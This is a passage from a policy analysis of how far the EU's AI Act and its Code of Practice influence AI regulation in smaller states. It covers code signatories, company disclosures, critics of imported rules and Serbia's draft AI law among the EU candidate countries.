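| Testing before release | Hardly, because the results concern the one model | Any resulting fixes, though the tests may not cover its language |
| Filters that check requests and answers outside the model | Yes, by the user's location | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Safety reports and incident reports | Yes, by sending them only to the AI Office | Only what the developer or the EU publishes |
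| Withdrawing the model after a bad result | Yes | Possibly a model that Europeans can no longer use |

Iradukunda seems to be right about the first three measures, which are probably the most valuable. Christoph is right about the reports, and filters are a problem for the view that every safeguard is part of the model. The small state would get much of the technical protection but very little of the information. Its regulator could not tell whether the developer had tested the model well, or whether the version on sale was the one the AI Office had read about. If the developer later weakened a filter there, nobody would have to tell the government.

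The developer could also launch in the small state before it sends the AI Office its report for the EU release. People there would then be using the model before any regulator had seen the evidence.

Paperwork might still spread if regulators elsewhere could easily reuse it. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that can prepare a safety report for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also read. The second option requires a common format that states which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical tests they ran and which dangers they covered. A regulator in another country could then decide whether the evidence was good enough without repeating the work. Christoph expects this to suit countries that import AI better than countries that hope to build their own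 testing industry.

A report in a common format would help a small state's regulator only if the developer shared it. The format makes sharing easier but doesn't give the developer a reason to share. The state would still need to ask for the report and have something the developer wanted.

Even when a developer applies a safety measure worldwide, the EU may not be the cause. California's SB 53 also binds large developers, and developers have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Because companies set their own risk criteria under the Code, a signatory's framework may partly describe what the company would have done anyway. Better evidence of EU influence would be a change a developer made to its model after the AI Office objected, and then kept in every market. The Commission's enforcement powers are probably too new to have led to such a change.

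### Who has signed the Code

About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, according to *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

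The total number of signatories is a poor measure of commitment to safety, because the safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Many of the other signatories are small or specialised companies for which only the transparency and copyright chapters are relevant. For frontier safety duties, it matters more that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all accepted the safety chapter.

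Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to satisfy the Commission another way. The European Commission lists it among the companies committed to a separate code on marking AI-generated content, so it doesn't oppose every EU code. In GovAI's data, Meta was also the company most likely to delay or withhold models in the EU, doing so for about 26 percent of its releases. Data protection law probably explains more of this than the AI Act does, but the pattern suggests that Meta needs the EU market less, for at least some of its models, than Bradford's first condition assumes.

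Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list either. A smaller state can't count on the Code to protect firms that rely on Chinese models, even if American companies apply it faithfully.

It is unclear whether the signatories follow the Code outside the EU. A company that signs makes no promise to the government of Ghana or Peru, and the Commission's list of signatories doesn't show where each company applies the measures. The worked case suggests that signatories will apply the measures built into the model almost everywhere and the reporting measures mainly in the EU, but this is inferred from costs rather than from what companies have done.

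### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has better data on ordinary companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the Foundation's analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation calls this a Brussels effect, but one that is "not yet broad-based".

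The 47 percent is a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies, about 386, had any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent, about 205, cited the Act, and 47 percent of that group, about 96, were non-EU companies. So non-EU companies that cite the Act make up roughly 3 percent of the whole sample.

The non-EU companies are also concentrated in rich markets. North America accounts for just under 40 percent of them, Asia for about 28 percent, and European countries outside the EU, such as the UK and Switzerland, for about 24 percent. Africa, Latin America and everywhere else account for around 8 percent, or about eight companies. Technology firms make up nearly 40 percent of the non-EU group. This fits Bradford's theory that companies that sell a lot to the EU adopt its rules first, but it is a poor sign for smaller states, whose own companies hardly appear in the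 group.

Hajdari's article describes nearly half of the companies citing the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it, but the location of their headquarters doesn't establish that. A software company in Seattle with customers in Spain may well be bound by the Act, as the same article later explains. Some of the 96 companies are presumably preparing to obey a law that applies to them. Greenleaf distinguishes this direct reach from market-driven spread.

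It's also hard to infer what a company does from the fact that it cites the Act. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* notes that an earlier report from the same project drew on public disclosures and survey responses, so it relied largely on companies' own accounts. A company that cites the Act may have redesigned its hiring software, or its lawyers may only have added a sentence to the annual report. Only 12.4 percent of all companies in the newer analysis had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to carry out the reviews. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

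Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on some basics, such as having a clear AI plan and board oversight. The Act could be the reason, but it is at least as likely that foreign companies that cite an EU law are large and already have good compliance departments. To test which explanation is right, the Foundation would have to follow the same companies over time and compare how they treat customers inside and outside the EU.

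*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the findings, argues that global companies may find it too complex and risky to run separate AI governance systems. It also notes that American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. The disclosures can't show which of these is happening with AI.

### Copying the Act itself

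Fewer governments have copied the AI Act than its supporters hoped. The think tank CEPA found that Peru had two AI laws that echo the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. In Africa, Kenya's 2026 bill sorts AI systems by risk on the EU model, according to iAfrica. Angola's draft goes further than the EU's law and would cover AI systems that affect Angolans anywhere in the world.

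Bradford's lobbying mechanism doesn't obviously explain any of these. It depends on exporters that have already paid to meet the EU's standard and want their rivals to do the same, and few companies have yet had to pay for the Act's high-risk duties. Legislators in Kenya or Peru more likely used the Act because it was the most complete text available, which is lesson-drawing. Almada adds that companies can also lobby against EU-style rules, and that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which authorities try different approaches to a shared problem and learn from the results. The Act's definition of an AI system gives this some support, since it came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

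Almada and Anca Radu, another legal scholar, doubt that copying the AI Act would spread the EU's values, even if it became common. The EU has wide powers to regulate products in its single market but limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as a product safety law, under which a provider checks a system against set requirements before selling it. Such checks work reasonably well for a machine that might injure someone, but less well for a right such as equal treatment, which a system can violate in one setting and respect in another.

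In the EU, other laws fill much of the gap. If an algorithm unfairly rejects a woman's loan application, she can also rely on data protection law, discrimination law and the courts that enforce them. A country that copies only the AI Act gets the product checks without those other laws, and its citizens may have weaker protection than Europeans under what looks like the same rule. The argument also casts doubt on whether the Act meets Bradford's third condition. If another country protects rights more strictly than the Act does, a company that meets the EU's standard still has more to do there.

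The risk is greatest where a copied law replaces a stronger domestic one. For a country with no AI rules, even product checks are probably an improvement, if someone carries them out. Legislators can also change what they borrow. Brazil's bill takes its framework from the AI Act but tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. Such changes are hard for a government to make when a foreign reward depends on the text.

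## The view that imported AI rules serve smaller states badly

A government that passes a foreign law to win a reward has to live with the law, whether or not the reward arrives. Some critics think this usually leaves smaller states worse off, and give three separate reasons. The rules may cost poorer economies too much, other countries may have written them for their own problems, and a state without frontier developers may waste its influence when it tries to govern frontier AI.

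### Costs to poorer economies

Bhatti makes the economic case in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation. Bhatti calls the Brussels effect "a form of coercion" and "regulatory imperialism", a charge that others now make against American trade deals. Bhatti equates the Brussels effect with regulatory imperialism, which usually means a deliberate effort to impose rules on other countries. In Bradford's theory, the Brussels effect is instead a by-product of companies' decisions.

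The charge of coercion fits adequacy decisions best, because there the EU sets a condition. In July 2025 the Commission had 16 of these decisions in operation, and only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all passed laws resembling the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but had not received a decision, although Brazil was close. Kenya had taken on the burden of the law without gaining adequacy, even though the EU had supported its bill and later held it up as a model.

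The charge of coercion is weaker for AI rules, because some governments can easily refuse them. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa have chosen not to pass laws like the AI Act, and one reason it gives for such resistance is that following the EU "is no longer essential".

ITIF also has an interest in the outcome. Its *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. EU digital rules bind most of these companies, and Bhatti argues at length that poorer countries gain from the presence of large technology firms. This is a good reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

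Several pieces of evidence for this view are weak. According to Bhatti, tighter restrictions on data cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1 percent and Indonesia's by 7.8 percent between 2013 and 2018. The figures come from an earlier ITIF study, and the GDPR took effect only in 2018, so copying it can hardly have caused the losses. Bhatti also blames the GDPR for data localisation (requirements to store or process data inside the country), although the GDPR's adequacy decisions and standard contracts exist to let personal data leave the EU.

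The company figures come mostly from Europe. According to research cited by ITIF, the GDPR lowered European firms' profits by an average of 8.1 percent, and those firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent compared with American ones. The effect on a small firm in Nairobi could be larger, because it has fewer lawyers, or smaller, because its regulator seldom checks. Kenya's data protection authority reported a resource gap of 76 percent in its plan for 2022 to 2025. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and fined nobody. ITIF concludes that transfers in Africa continue "much as before", with extra paperwork. The paperwork wastes a small authority's time, but ITIF's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that these laws have done great damage to trade.

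*The Brussels effect in Africa* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel, 2025) provides better evidence. It sorts 54 African countries by whether their rules on sending personal data abroad follow an open model, which includes countries with no rules at all, a conditional model like the EU's, or a control model like China's. It then compares trade in digital services with trade in other services between the same pairs of countries as the rules changed. Pairs traded more in digital services when they shared the open model and less when they shared the EU's.

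The estimates in Ferracane and colleagues' draft imply that sharing the EU's model was associated with roughly 6 to 8 percent less digital trade, relative to other services, and sharing the open model with about 11 percent more. Comprehensive data protection laws were also associated with less trade, mainly between low-income countries and between countries at different income levels. The researchers suspect that firms in the poorest countries don't sell enough to recover the cost of compliance. They looked at Africa directly, and their findings support Bhatti's main point.

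The sums are modest, though. In the published version, Ferracane and colleagues estimate that open data flows across Africa would raise digital services trade within the continent by 10.3 percent, or about $125 million. They urge caution about this estimate because much of the trade data for African countries is itself estimated. Their study also leaves out trade with Europe, where a GDPR-style law is supposed to help. Bhatti cites separate research linking adequacy decisions to as much as 14 percent more digital trade. If both results are right, a country does worst when it has a GDPR-style law but no adequacy decision, as Kenya did.

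The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) offers the best reply to the economic criticism. It models the benefits of trust as well as the costs of compliance. In its model, if every country scrapped its rules on data flows, trade would become cheaper, but firms and customers would trust each other less, and world GDP would fall by nearly 1 percent. If every country instead combined open flows with safeguards, low-income and lower-middle-income economies would gain the most, at over 4 percent of GDP. The OECD counts regimes built on adequacy findings and approved contracts as open flows with safeguards, so the model does not support a general case against GDPR-style transfer rules.

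These scenarios are hypothetical, and the gains depend on how much trust the rules create. They also assume that all countries act together, which no small state can arrange. For a single low-income country deciding what to do next year, the African study is probably the better guide, despite its weak data. It recommends technical help with compliance costs, whereas Bhatti advises rejecting EU-style rules wholesale.

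All of this evidence concerns data protection. Nobody can measure what the AI Act's high-risk duties cost a poorer country, because those duties don't yet apply, even in the EU. The costs would also fall on different firms, since almost every business holds personal data but far fewer sell software that sorts job applicants.

### Rules that other countries wrote

People can object to a rule they had no part in writing, even if it burdens them little. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, make this case for what they call the Global Majority, meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. They argue that wealthy countries and large companies set the terms of AI governance, and that everyone else is expected to fit in.

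Guatemala had no specific AI law in 2025. If its exporters lobbied for a copy of the AI Act, as Bradford's theory predicts, Guatemalans would live under rules drawn up by European officials they did not elect and cannot remove. Candidates for EU membership also adopt rules they didn't write, but they can vote on changing them once they join, which Guatemala will never be able to do.

Global Majority countries have helped write some AI rules but not others. Only EU institutions and member governments voted on the AI Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding international treaty on AI. No Global Majority country was among its signatories in July 2025, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has 194 member states and adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in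 2021, but the recommendation is not binding. Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help start such efforts, rather than just observe them or sign a finished text.

They also show how local priorities can differ from the EU's. The African Union, which has 55 member states, published an AI strategy in 2024 that groups risks by the harm they could do to African societies:

- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies.
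- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and poor data protection.
- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

A country that copied the AI Act would get detailed duties for exam-scoring software and very little on a data centre's water supply. Adapting the law could also take staff away from other work, because a small ministry may have only a handful of people who understand the subject. Guatemala adopted a national cybersecurity strategy in 2018 and has struggled to carry it out because it lacks money, infrastructure and political will. If the same officials spent two years adapting the AI Act, the strategy would presumably be delayed further.

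There are good replies to this view. Every country makes laws that bind foreign companies without giving foreigners a vote, and Okolo and Raji report that AI bills in Chile and Mexico would also reach systems run from abroad. Nobody requires Guatemala to copy the AI Act, so the complaint is strongest where an outside body rewards a country for adopting its text. Priorities also overlap, since both the African Union and the EU are concerned about bias and discrimination.

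A home-grown law does not necessarily follow local priorities either. One of Nigeria's pending AI bills does not use the EU's risk levels, but it also has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth. Okolo and Raji show convincingly that African and European priorities differ, but not that copying European rules causes African priorities to be neglected. A lack of money or staff could cause that neglect on its own.

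The argument about legitimacy holds even if the rules are useful. A woman in Guatemala City whose bank uses an unfair algorithm may welcome a European rule and still reasonably want her own legislature to decide whether to adopt it. The EU could meet part of the objection fairly easily by assessing how a proposed digital law would affect poorer countries and consulting them before the text is final. Bhatti, who disagrees with most EU digital policy, also complains that European lawmakers give these effects little or no attention.

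### Leverage over frontier developers

Bhatti thinks EU rules have too much force abroad, while Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks they have too little. Both could be right, because the EU can put heavy pressure on a government that needs access to its market and still fail to influence an American AI company that the White House supports.

In January 2026, Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety advocates should stop trying to influence frontier development from countries that don't host it. Leicht counts the EU as a middle power, so the argument applies more strongly to smaller states. Most of its six main steps are empirical.

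| Step in Leicht's argument | Kind of claim | Support so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US and China develop frontier AI, so other states can only press from outside | Empirical | Strong |
| When a foreign rule becomes burdensome, developers will enlist the US government and avoid it | Empirical forecast | Largely untested, since EU enforcement began only in August 2026 |
| Outside pressure gets weaker as AI becomes a prominent political issue | Empirical | Plausible, mainly from a comparison with the GDPR |
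| Advocates who try it lose credibility, both at home and in the US | Empirical | Leicht's observations, without measurements |
| Effort spent this way is lost to other work | Partly empirical | Likely for staff and money, less clear for credibility |
| Helping these countries handle deployment does more good | Value judgement that depends on the earlier steps | Disputed |

Third, Leicht doesn't expect AI rules to repeat the GDPR's success. Officials could build data protection rules quietly, and the rules were well entrenched by the time companies and foreign governments objected. With AI, though, the objections come early. Leicht adds that advocates have made things worse by announcing that they want to constrain the United States from abroad, which helps American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports.

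Leicht argues that these governments should concentrate on what happens after a model is released. They should strengthen their defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, because they will probably prepare more slowly than the great powers. They should also plan for an economy in which income moves from their workers to American AI companies that they cannot easily tax. Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related argument in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

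Leicht makes an exception for countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, which have real leverage, though using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". In an interview with Reed, Leicht also proposed that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. A country of five million people with no chip industry has neither option. In a comment on an online forum, Oladimeji objects that even the advice to pursue the national interest is better suited to places with working institutions and technical capacity, such as Canada, the EU and the UK, than to weaker states.

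Some of Leicht's evidence is now dated. The essay cites repeated delays to the AI Act, but the Commission got its powers over general-purpose models on schedule and has begun to question developers. That is still far short of forcing a developer to make an expensive change to a model, which is where Leicht expects enforcement to fail.

A more basic objection is that development and deployment are hard to separate. To protect its hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, a government needs to know what new models can do, preferably before attackers find out. Much of that information comes from the developer's own tests and incident reports. Requiring this evidence as a condition would serve the national interest in the way Leicht recommends and would hardly constrain development. Leicht's argument is therefore much stronger against a small state that demands changes to a model than against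 one that asks to see the test results.

Leicht would probably answer that even a request for information uses up goodwill in Washington, and that California's SB 53 already makes developers publish a good deal. In the essay, Leicht doubts that the EU's Code of Practice adds much transparency beyond that law. The reply has some force, because anyone can read what SB 53 makes public. But a summary written for the general public may leave out what a hospital's security team needs to know.

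Forethought, a research group, disagrees with Leicht about giving up on development. It wants middle powers to preserve their economic and military leverage and use it to ensure that a superintelligent AI would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. That would greatly influence how companies build AI, but it again depends on leverage most smaller states lack.

### Results that would count against each critic

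The critics don't set tests for themselves, but their claims imply some.

- Bhatti's economic claim would fail if poorer countries that adopted EU-style rules did better afterwards than similar countries that didn't, after counting compliance costs for small firms and the regulator's budget. The charge of coercion would fail if governments could refuse the rules at little cost, or usually adopted them when the EU had offered nothing.
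- Okolo and Raji's objection would lose much of its force if smaller states had changed the substance of a rule before it became final. It would also weaken if a government rewrote an imported law around its own priorities and the sender still delivered the reward.
- Leicht would be wrong about leverage if the Commission made a developer change a frontier model at real cost and held firm when Washington objected. For smaller states, a lower bar would do: one of them would have to obtain useful safety evidence by setting a condition, without losing access to the model or influence over other AI questions.

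## Does the prospect of EU membership produce working AI law?

Among smaller states, conditionality should be most likely to produce working AI law in the EU candidate countries, because they have the most to gain. Serbia has promised an AI law by the end of 2026. So far it has a working group and a draft, which one prominent critic says leaves out the protections Serbia most needs.

### Chapters, benchmarks and grades

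The EU negotiates membership in 33 chapters, each covering one area of law, and since 2020 it has grouped them into six clusters. The AI Act comes under Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media. That chapter belongs to Cluster 3, along with seven others on subjects such as tax, customs and education.

Commission officials first compare the candidate's laws with the EU's. The member states then decide unanimously whether to open a cluster, and they may set opening benchmarks that the candidate must meet first. For each chapter they also set closing benchmarks, such as passing a law, creating an agency or showing that the agency has handled real cases. Once the candidate has met these, the member states provisionally close the chapter. They can reopen it if the country slips back or EU law changes, and nothing is final until every member has ratified an accession treaty.

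The Commission reports on each country every year and gives every chapter two grades. According to European Western Balkans' *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026), one grade is for the country's overall level of preparation, on a five-step scale from "early stage" to "well advanced", and the other is for its progress over the past year.

Passing a single law usually does little to improve a country's chance of joining the EU. In the invented example used earlier, one law raised that chance from 10 to 80 percent, which is realistic only if the member states have made the law a condition of membership. The AI Act is one of thousands of EU acts. If copying it raised the chance by one percentage point, a government that valued membership at 100 units would gain one unit, and almost any drawback would outweigh that. A closing benchmark gives the government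 a stronger reason to pass the law, because the chapter and the accession talks can't close until the law is in place.

Montenegro opened Chapter 10 of its EU accession talks in 2014, long before anyone drafted the AI Act, and provisionally closed it in December 2024. By then the Act had been in force for four months, but none of its duties applied yet and Montenegro had no AI law. The most obvious time for the member states to demand an AI regulator had therefore passed, although they could still reopen the chapter.

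### The candidates in November 2026

The Commission published its latest reports on 4 November 2026. The table combines The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) with average grades from European Western Balkans, which did not score Moldova or Ukraine. To calculate the averages, European Western Balkans converted the five levels of preparation into scores from 1 to 5.

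| Country | Average score | Position in the accession process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montenegro | 3.98, up from 3.45 | 21 chapters provisionally closed; could close the rest by the end of the year |
| Albania | 3.31, up from 2.8 | All clusters open; four chapters on the way to closure |
| Moldova | – | Four clusters opened in the past year; ready to open the others |
| Ukraine | – | Four clusters opened in the past year; ready to open the others |
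| Serbia | 3.13, little changed | No substantive progress in the talks |
| North Macedonia | 3.13, little changed | Still has to adopt constitutional amendments it promised |
| Kosovo | 2.11, unchanged | Reforms stalled during a long institutional crisis |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1.67, unchanged | "Increasingly disengaging" from its EU path |

Turkey's talks have stood still since 2018, and the Commission calls Georgia "a candidate country in name only".

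Montenegro has moved quickly since then. It closed the chapters on free movement of goods and on food safety on 6 November (European Commission, *Enlargement*, 2026), and those on taxation and regional policy on 19 November (Council of the EU, *Enlargement*, 2026). That would bring its total of closed chapters to 25. Montenegro's target for joining is the end of 2028 (OSW, a Polish research centre, *Catching the last train*, 2026). Albania is working towards a 2027 deadline, and in September the Commission was preparing to support it (Euronews, *EU Commission poised to back Albania's 2027 accession deadline*, 2026).

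The countries with the best prospects of membership also improved the most, as the external incentives model predicts. But their reforms could instead have improved their prospects, since member states advance the applications of countries that are already reforming more quickly.

Serbia's record on Cluster 3 fits the model less closely, because Serbia has prepared fairly well in these areas without receiving even the next step towards membership. Subotić reports in *Raspakivanje klastera 3* that Serbia averages 3.44 there, its best result for any cluster, even though it has spent five years trying to get the cluster opened.

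### A law that cannot yet apply

*Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026), a paper for the digital rights organisation SHARE Foundation, analyses another legal problem for candidates that want to adopt the AI Act. When the EU designed its negotiating chapters, most of the law in them took the form of directives. A directive sets a goal and each country writes its own law to reach it, so a candidate can pass that law early and keep it after joining. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national law. A candidate has to be ready to apply it on the day it joins but cannot apply it as EU law before then. Any national copy it writes in the meantime becomes redundant on accession.

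The EU has adopted more than thirty major digital regulations in about a decade but has no official guidance on how candidate countries should prepare for them. The Commission's 2025 report recommended that Serbia align its law with the AI Act, according to EUpravo zato's *2025 enlargement package in Brussels*. Serbia still had to decide whether to copy the Act's text, prepare a law for later or set up a regulator first.

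The AI Act is hard for a candidate country to copy because it divides supervision between member states' authorities and the Commission, which alone supervises general-purpose models. A candidate has no role in that system. Suppose a company in Belgrade builds software that sorts job applications, and a Serbian agency approves it under a Serbian copy of the Act. The company would still have to meet the EU's requirements to sell the software in Vienna, unless the EU had agreed to recognise the Serbian procedure.

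Krivokapić and Muftić sort the candidates by how long they are likely to wait for accession. In their view, Montenegro and Albania should mostly pass "stand-by" acts, which take effect on the day of accession. Until then, the two countries should repeal conflicting laws and build up the national authorities they will need, without trying to reproduce the Commission's role.

Ukraine and Moldova have moved fast politically, but their institutions are under strain. Relying only on stand-by acts could leave them exposed to threats such as disinformation and election interference. Krivokapić and Muftić advise them to adopt selected high-priority rules now, with safeguards for fundamental rights, while building capacity.

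Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Kosovo may wait five to ten years or longer to join the EU, and a stand-by act would leave a gap until then. For laws like the AI Act, they should first identify what is missing and which institutions would implement them, and only then pass a temporary law covering the parts that matter domestically.

The advice rests on legal reasoning, since no candidate country has gone far enough to test it. The stand-by act is probably its weakest point, because Krivokapić and Muftić want regulators to gain practical enforcement experience before accession, and a regulator can't investigate anyone under a law that isn't in force.

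The advice also makes the external incentives model harder to test. The model predicts that the countries closest to membership will adopt AI rules first, but if they follow Krivokapić and Muftić, those countries have the least need for their own AI statute, because the EU's will soon apply to them. Montenegro could lack an AI law because it is preparing sensibly or because nobody has started. Researchers might be able to tell which by counting trained inspectors, but not by counting statutes.

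### Serbia's bill, step by step

Serbia's Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation has set up a working group to draft a full AI law, according to the news report *Ministarstvo formiralo radnu grupu za izradu nacrta Zakona o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026). In June 2026, Irena Đorđević Šušić of NALED, an association that promotes local economic development, said the draft essentially mirrored the EU's act. The working group had met once by then, according to another report, *NALED* (2026).

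Đorđević Šušić said that the government would send the bill to the EU for approval, and that the plan allowed nine months for this and for the detailed rules that go with the law. Nine months from June is March 2027, but the aim was to have the law by the end of 2026.

The EU can influence Serbian law by offering money that Serbia wants, though it has no legal power to approve a Serbian statute. *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, an analysis published by Vreme in October, explains that Serbia must pass its AI law by the end of the year to draw funds from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, which pays for reforms step by step.

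In August, Marija Gnjatović, a state secretary at the ministry, repeated the deadline. The law would require documentation on the accuracy and effects of high-risk systems and create a separate regulator and a register of AI systems, according to *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine* (2026).

It is unclear whether the bill would place duties on developers of general-purpose models. The description given at the June event covers AI "systems and models", which could mean anything from a hospital's scan-reading software to the model behind ChatGPT. If the bill covers general-purpose models, Serbia's new agency would take on work that the EU gives to the Commission. Krivokapić and Muftić advise candidate countries against doing this.

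Ana Toskić Cvetinović, of the civil society organisation Partners Serbia, told Vreme that the working version looked almost copied from the AI Act, but that the drafters had left out some of the points that matter most in Serbia. Her biggest objection is that they kept the exclusion for military and defence systems. The AI Act excludes these systems because member states regulate them for themselves. The same exclusion has a different legal effect in a Serbian law, where it leaves those systems out of the one statute that could have covered them, just as a new drone factory has opened in Belgrade. EU members may also have gaps in their national rules on military AI, but the AI Act did not create those gaps.

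The working version also lacks some safeguards for sensitive data, such as health and welfare records, that exist in both the AI Act and Serbia's data protection law. Separate amendments to the data protection law would restrict people's rights when an organisation processes their data for AI. If both texts passed in this form, Serbia would have an AI law that resembled the EU's but weaker protection than it has today. Almada and Radu's warning about copying the Act without the laws around it applies here, but Serbia already has one of those laws and its government is proposing to weaken it.

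Under the working version, the government would appoint the head of the AI agency and approve its budget. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, and Toskić Cvetinović doubts that this one could. The working version also omits the roles that the Act gives to civil society and academics. Copying may partly explain the omission, because the Act places its main advisory bodies at EU level and a national version has to create its own, although the drafters did create an agency and a register.

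These are one critic's objections to an unfinished text, and the government could still address them. In early October, the working version was the only draft, and it was not official. A student-led list won the parliamentary election later that month and may put EU accession to a referendum, according to headlines published alongside The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). Adoption by the end of December now looks unlikely, and the new government may want a different law.

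Serbia's experience so far is better evidence that EU money advances AI legislation than that the prospect of membership does. Work on Serbia's AI bill sped up in a year when its accession talks made no substantive progress, while the Growth Plan attached a payment and a date to the bill. This fits the external incentives model. Serbia also has its own reasons to regulate, having adopted its first AI strategy in 2019, so the payment may mainly explain why work on the bill sped up.

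### Five other countries

If Montenegro joins the EU at the end of 2028, all the postponed high-risk duties will already apply there, so its authorities would have to enforce them from the first day unless the accession treaty gave it extra time. That leaves a country of little more than 600,000 people only about two years to find and train staff.

Albania's government has been quicker to use AI than to supervise it. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the "minister" for public procurement. An Albanian regulator would probably have to examine the government's own systems early on, so it would need a kind of independence that a stand-by act can't provide.

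For now, an AI law would do almost nothing to bring North Macedonia closer to EU membership. Accession talks can't move on until the country adopts the constitutional amendments it has promised, which would recognise its Bulgarian minority. If it passes an AI law anyway, the likelier reasons are domestic demand, advice from abroad or EU money.

In 2023, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation chose to give companies voluntary tools first, such as codes of conduct and ways to assess a system's effects, and to introduce a law based on the AI Act later. This plan is close to what Krivokapić and Muftić now recommend for Ukraine, and it spares the government from enforcing complex rules during a war. The drawback is that companies can decline to use the voluntary tools.

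Moldova has concentrated on data protection. It passed a new law modelled on the GDPR in 2024 and gave organisations until August 2026 to prepare. Krivokapić and Muftić think data protection should come first, because other digital laws rely on the rights and definitions in the GDPR.

Some candidates have also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Moldova and Georgia signed on the day it opened in September 2024, and Ukraine followed in 2025. Signing commits a state to little, because a state is bound only once it ratifies, and even then it has some choice over how to apply the convention to private companies. Georgia signed a few months after its EU bid had begun to stall, which shows that the treaty is only loosely connected to accession. The Commission still describes Georgia's accession process as "de facto halted".

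### Who would enforce the rules

No law has created Serbia's AI agency, so it has no staff or budget. Most EU members set up their own supervision late, so the lack of a regulator does not yet show that Serbia is complying only on paper. Data protection is a better guide to what might happen, because Serbia has had a law modelled on the GDPR since 2018.

That law copied most of the GDPR's rights and duties but not its penalties. A company that seriously breaks the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum in Serbia is 2 million dinars, or about €17,000, which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

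The authority has still had some influence. In 2019 the interior ministry was installing cameras in Belgrade that could support facial recognition, and the law required it to assess the effects on people's privacy. The data protection commissioner found the assessment inadequate. The government later proposed police laws that would have given such surveillance a legal basis, but withdrew them in 2021 and 2022 after public criticism. The commissioner did not achieve this alone, but campaigners and an independent official were able to cite a specific imported rule. Parliament elects the commissioner, whereas the government would choose the head of the AI agency.

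Serbia's wider reform record is worse. The Intersectoral Working Group, a civil society monitoring group, checked whether Serbia had carried out the reforms it promised in return for Growth Plan money. According to its *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026), 37 steps were due by the end of 2025, eight of them digital. The Commission had already approved three. The group judged that Serbia had achieved six of the remaining 34, or 18 percent. Almost all of these six were technical changes to legislation or numerical targets, according to the executive summary, *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026).

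This is close to a textbook case of paper compliance, since Serbia did best on the steps that required only a text or a number. The group's members campaign for deeper reform, so they may grade strictly. But the European Parliament reached a similar view in July, when it voted by 468 to 116 for a resolution that criticises the "persistent gap" between Serbia's laws and their implementation (European Parliament, *2025 Commission report on Serbia*, 2026). Neither document assesses AI rules, but an AI agency would work within the same administration.

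Some governments may also prefer weak rules. Krivokapić and Muftić observe that incumbents in candidate countries sometimes benefit politically from the absence of regulation. This suggests that training and money have limited effect. A government that relies on welfare software or surveillance cameras has a reason to keep the regulator small, and a larger EU grant for the regulator would not remove that reason.

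### Copying a text whose dates have moved

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties about a month after the Serbian working group's first reported meeting. A candidate country that passes a copy of the Act in December 2026 could choose its starting date in several ways, with quite different results.

| How the candidate sets the date for stand-alone high-risk systems | When the duties start | Result |
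| --- | --- | --- |
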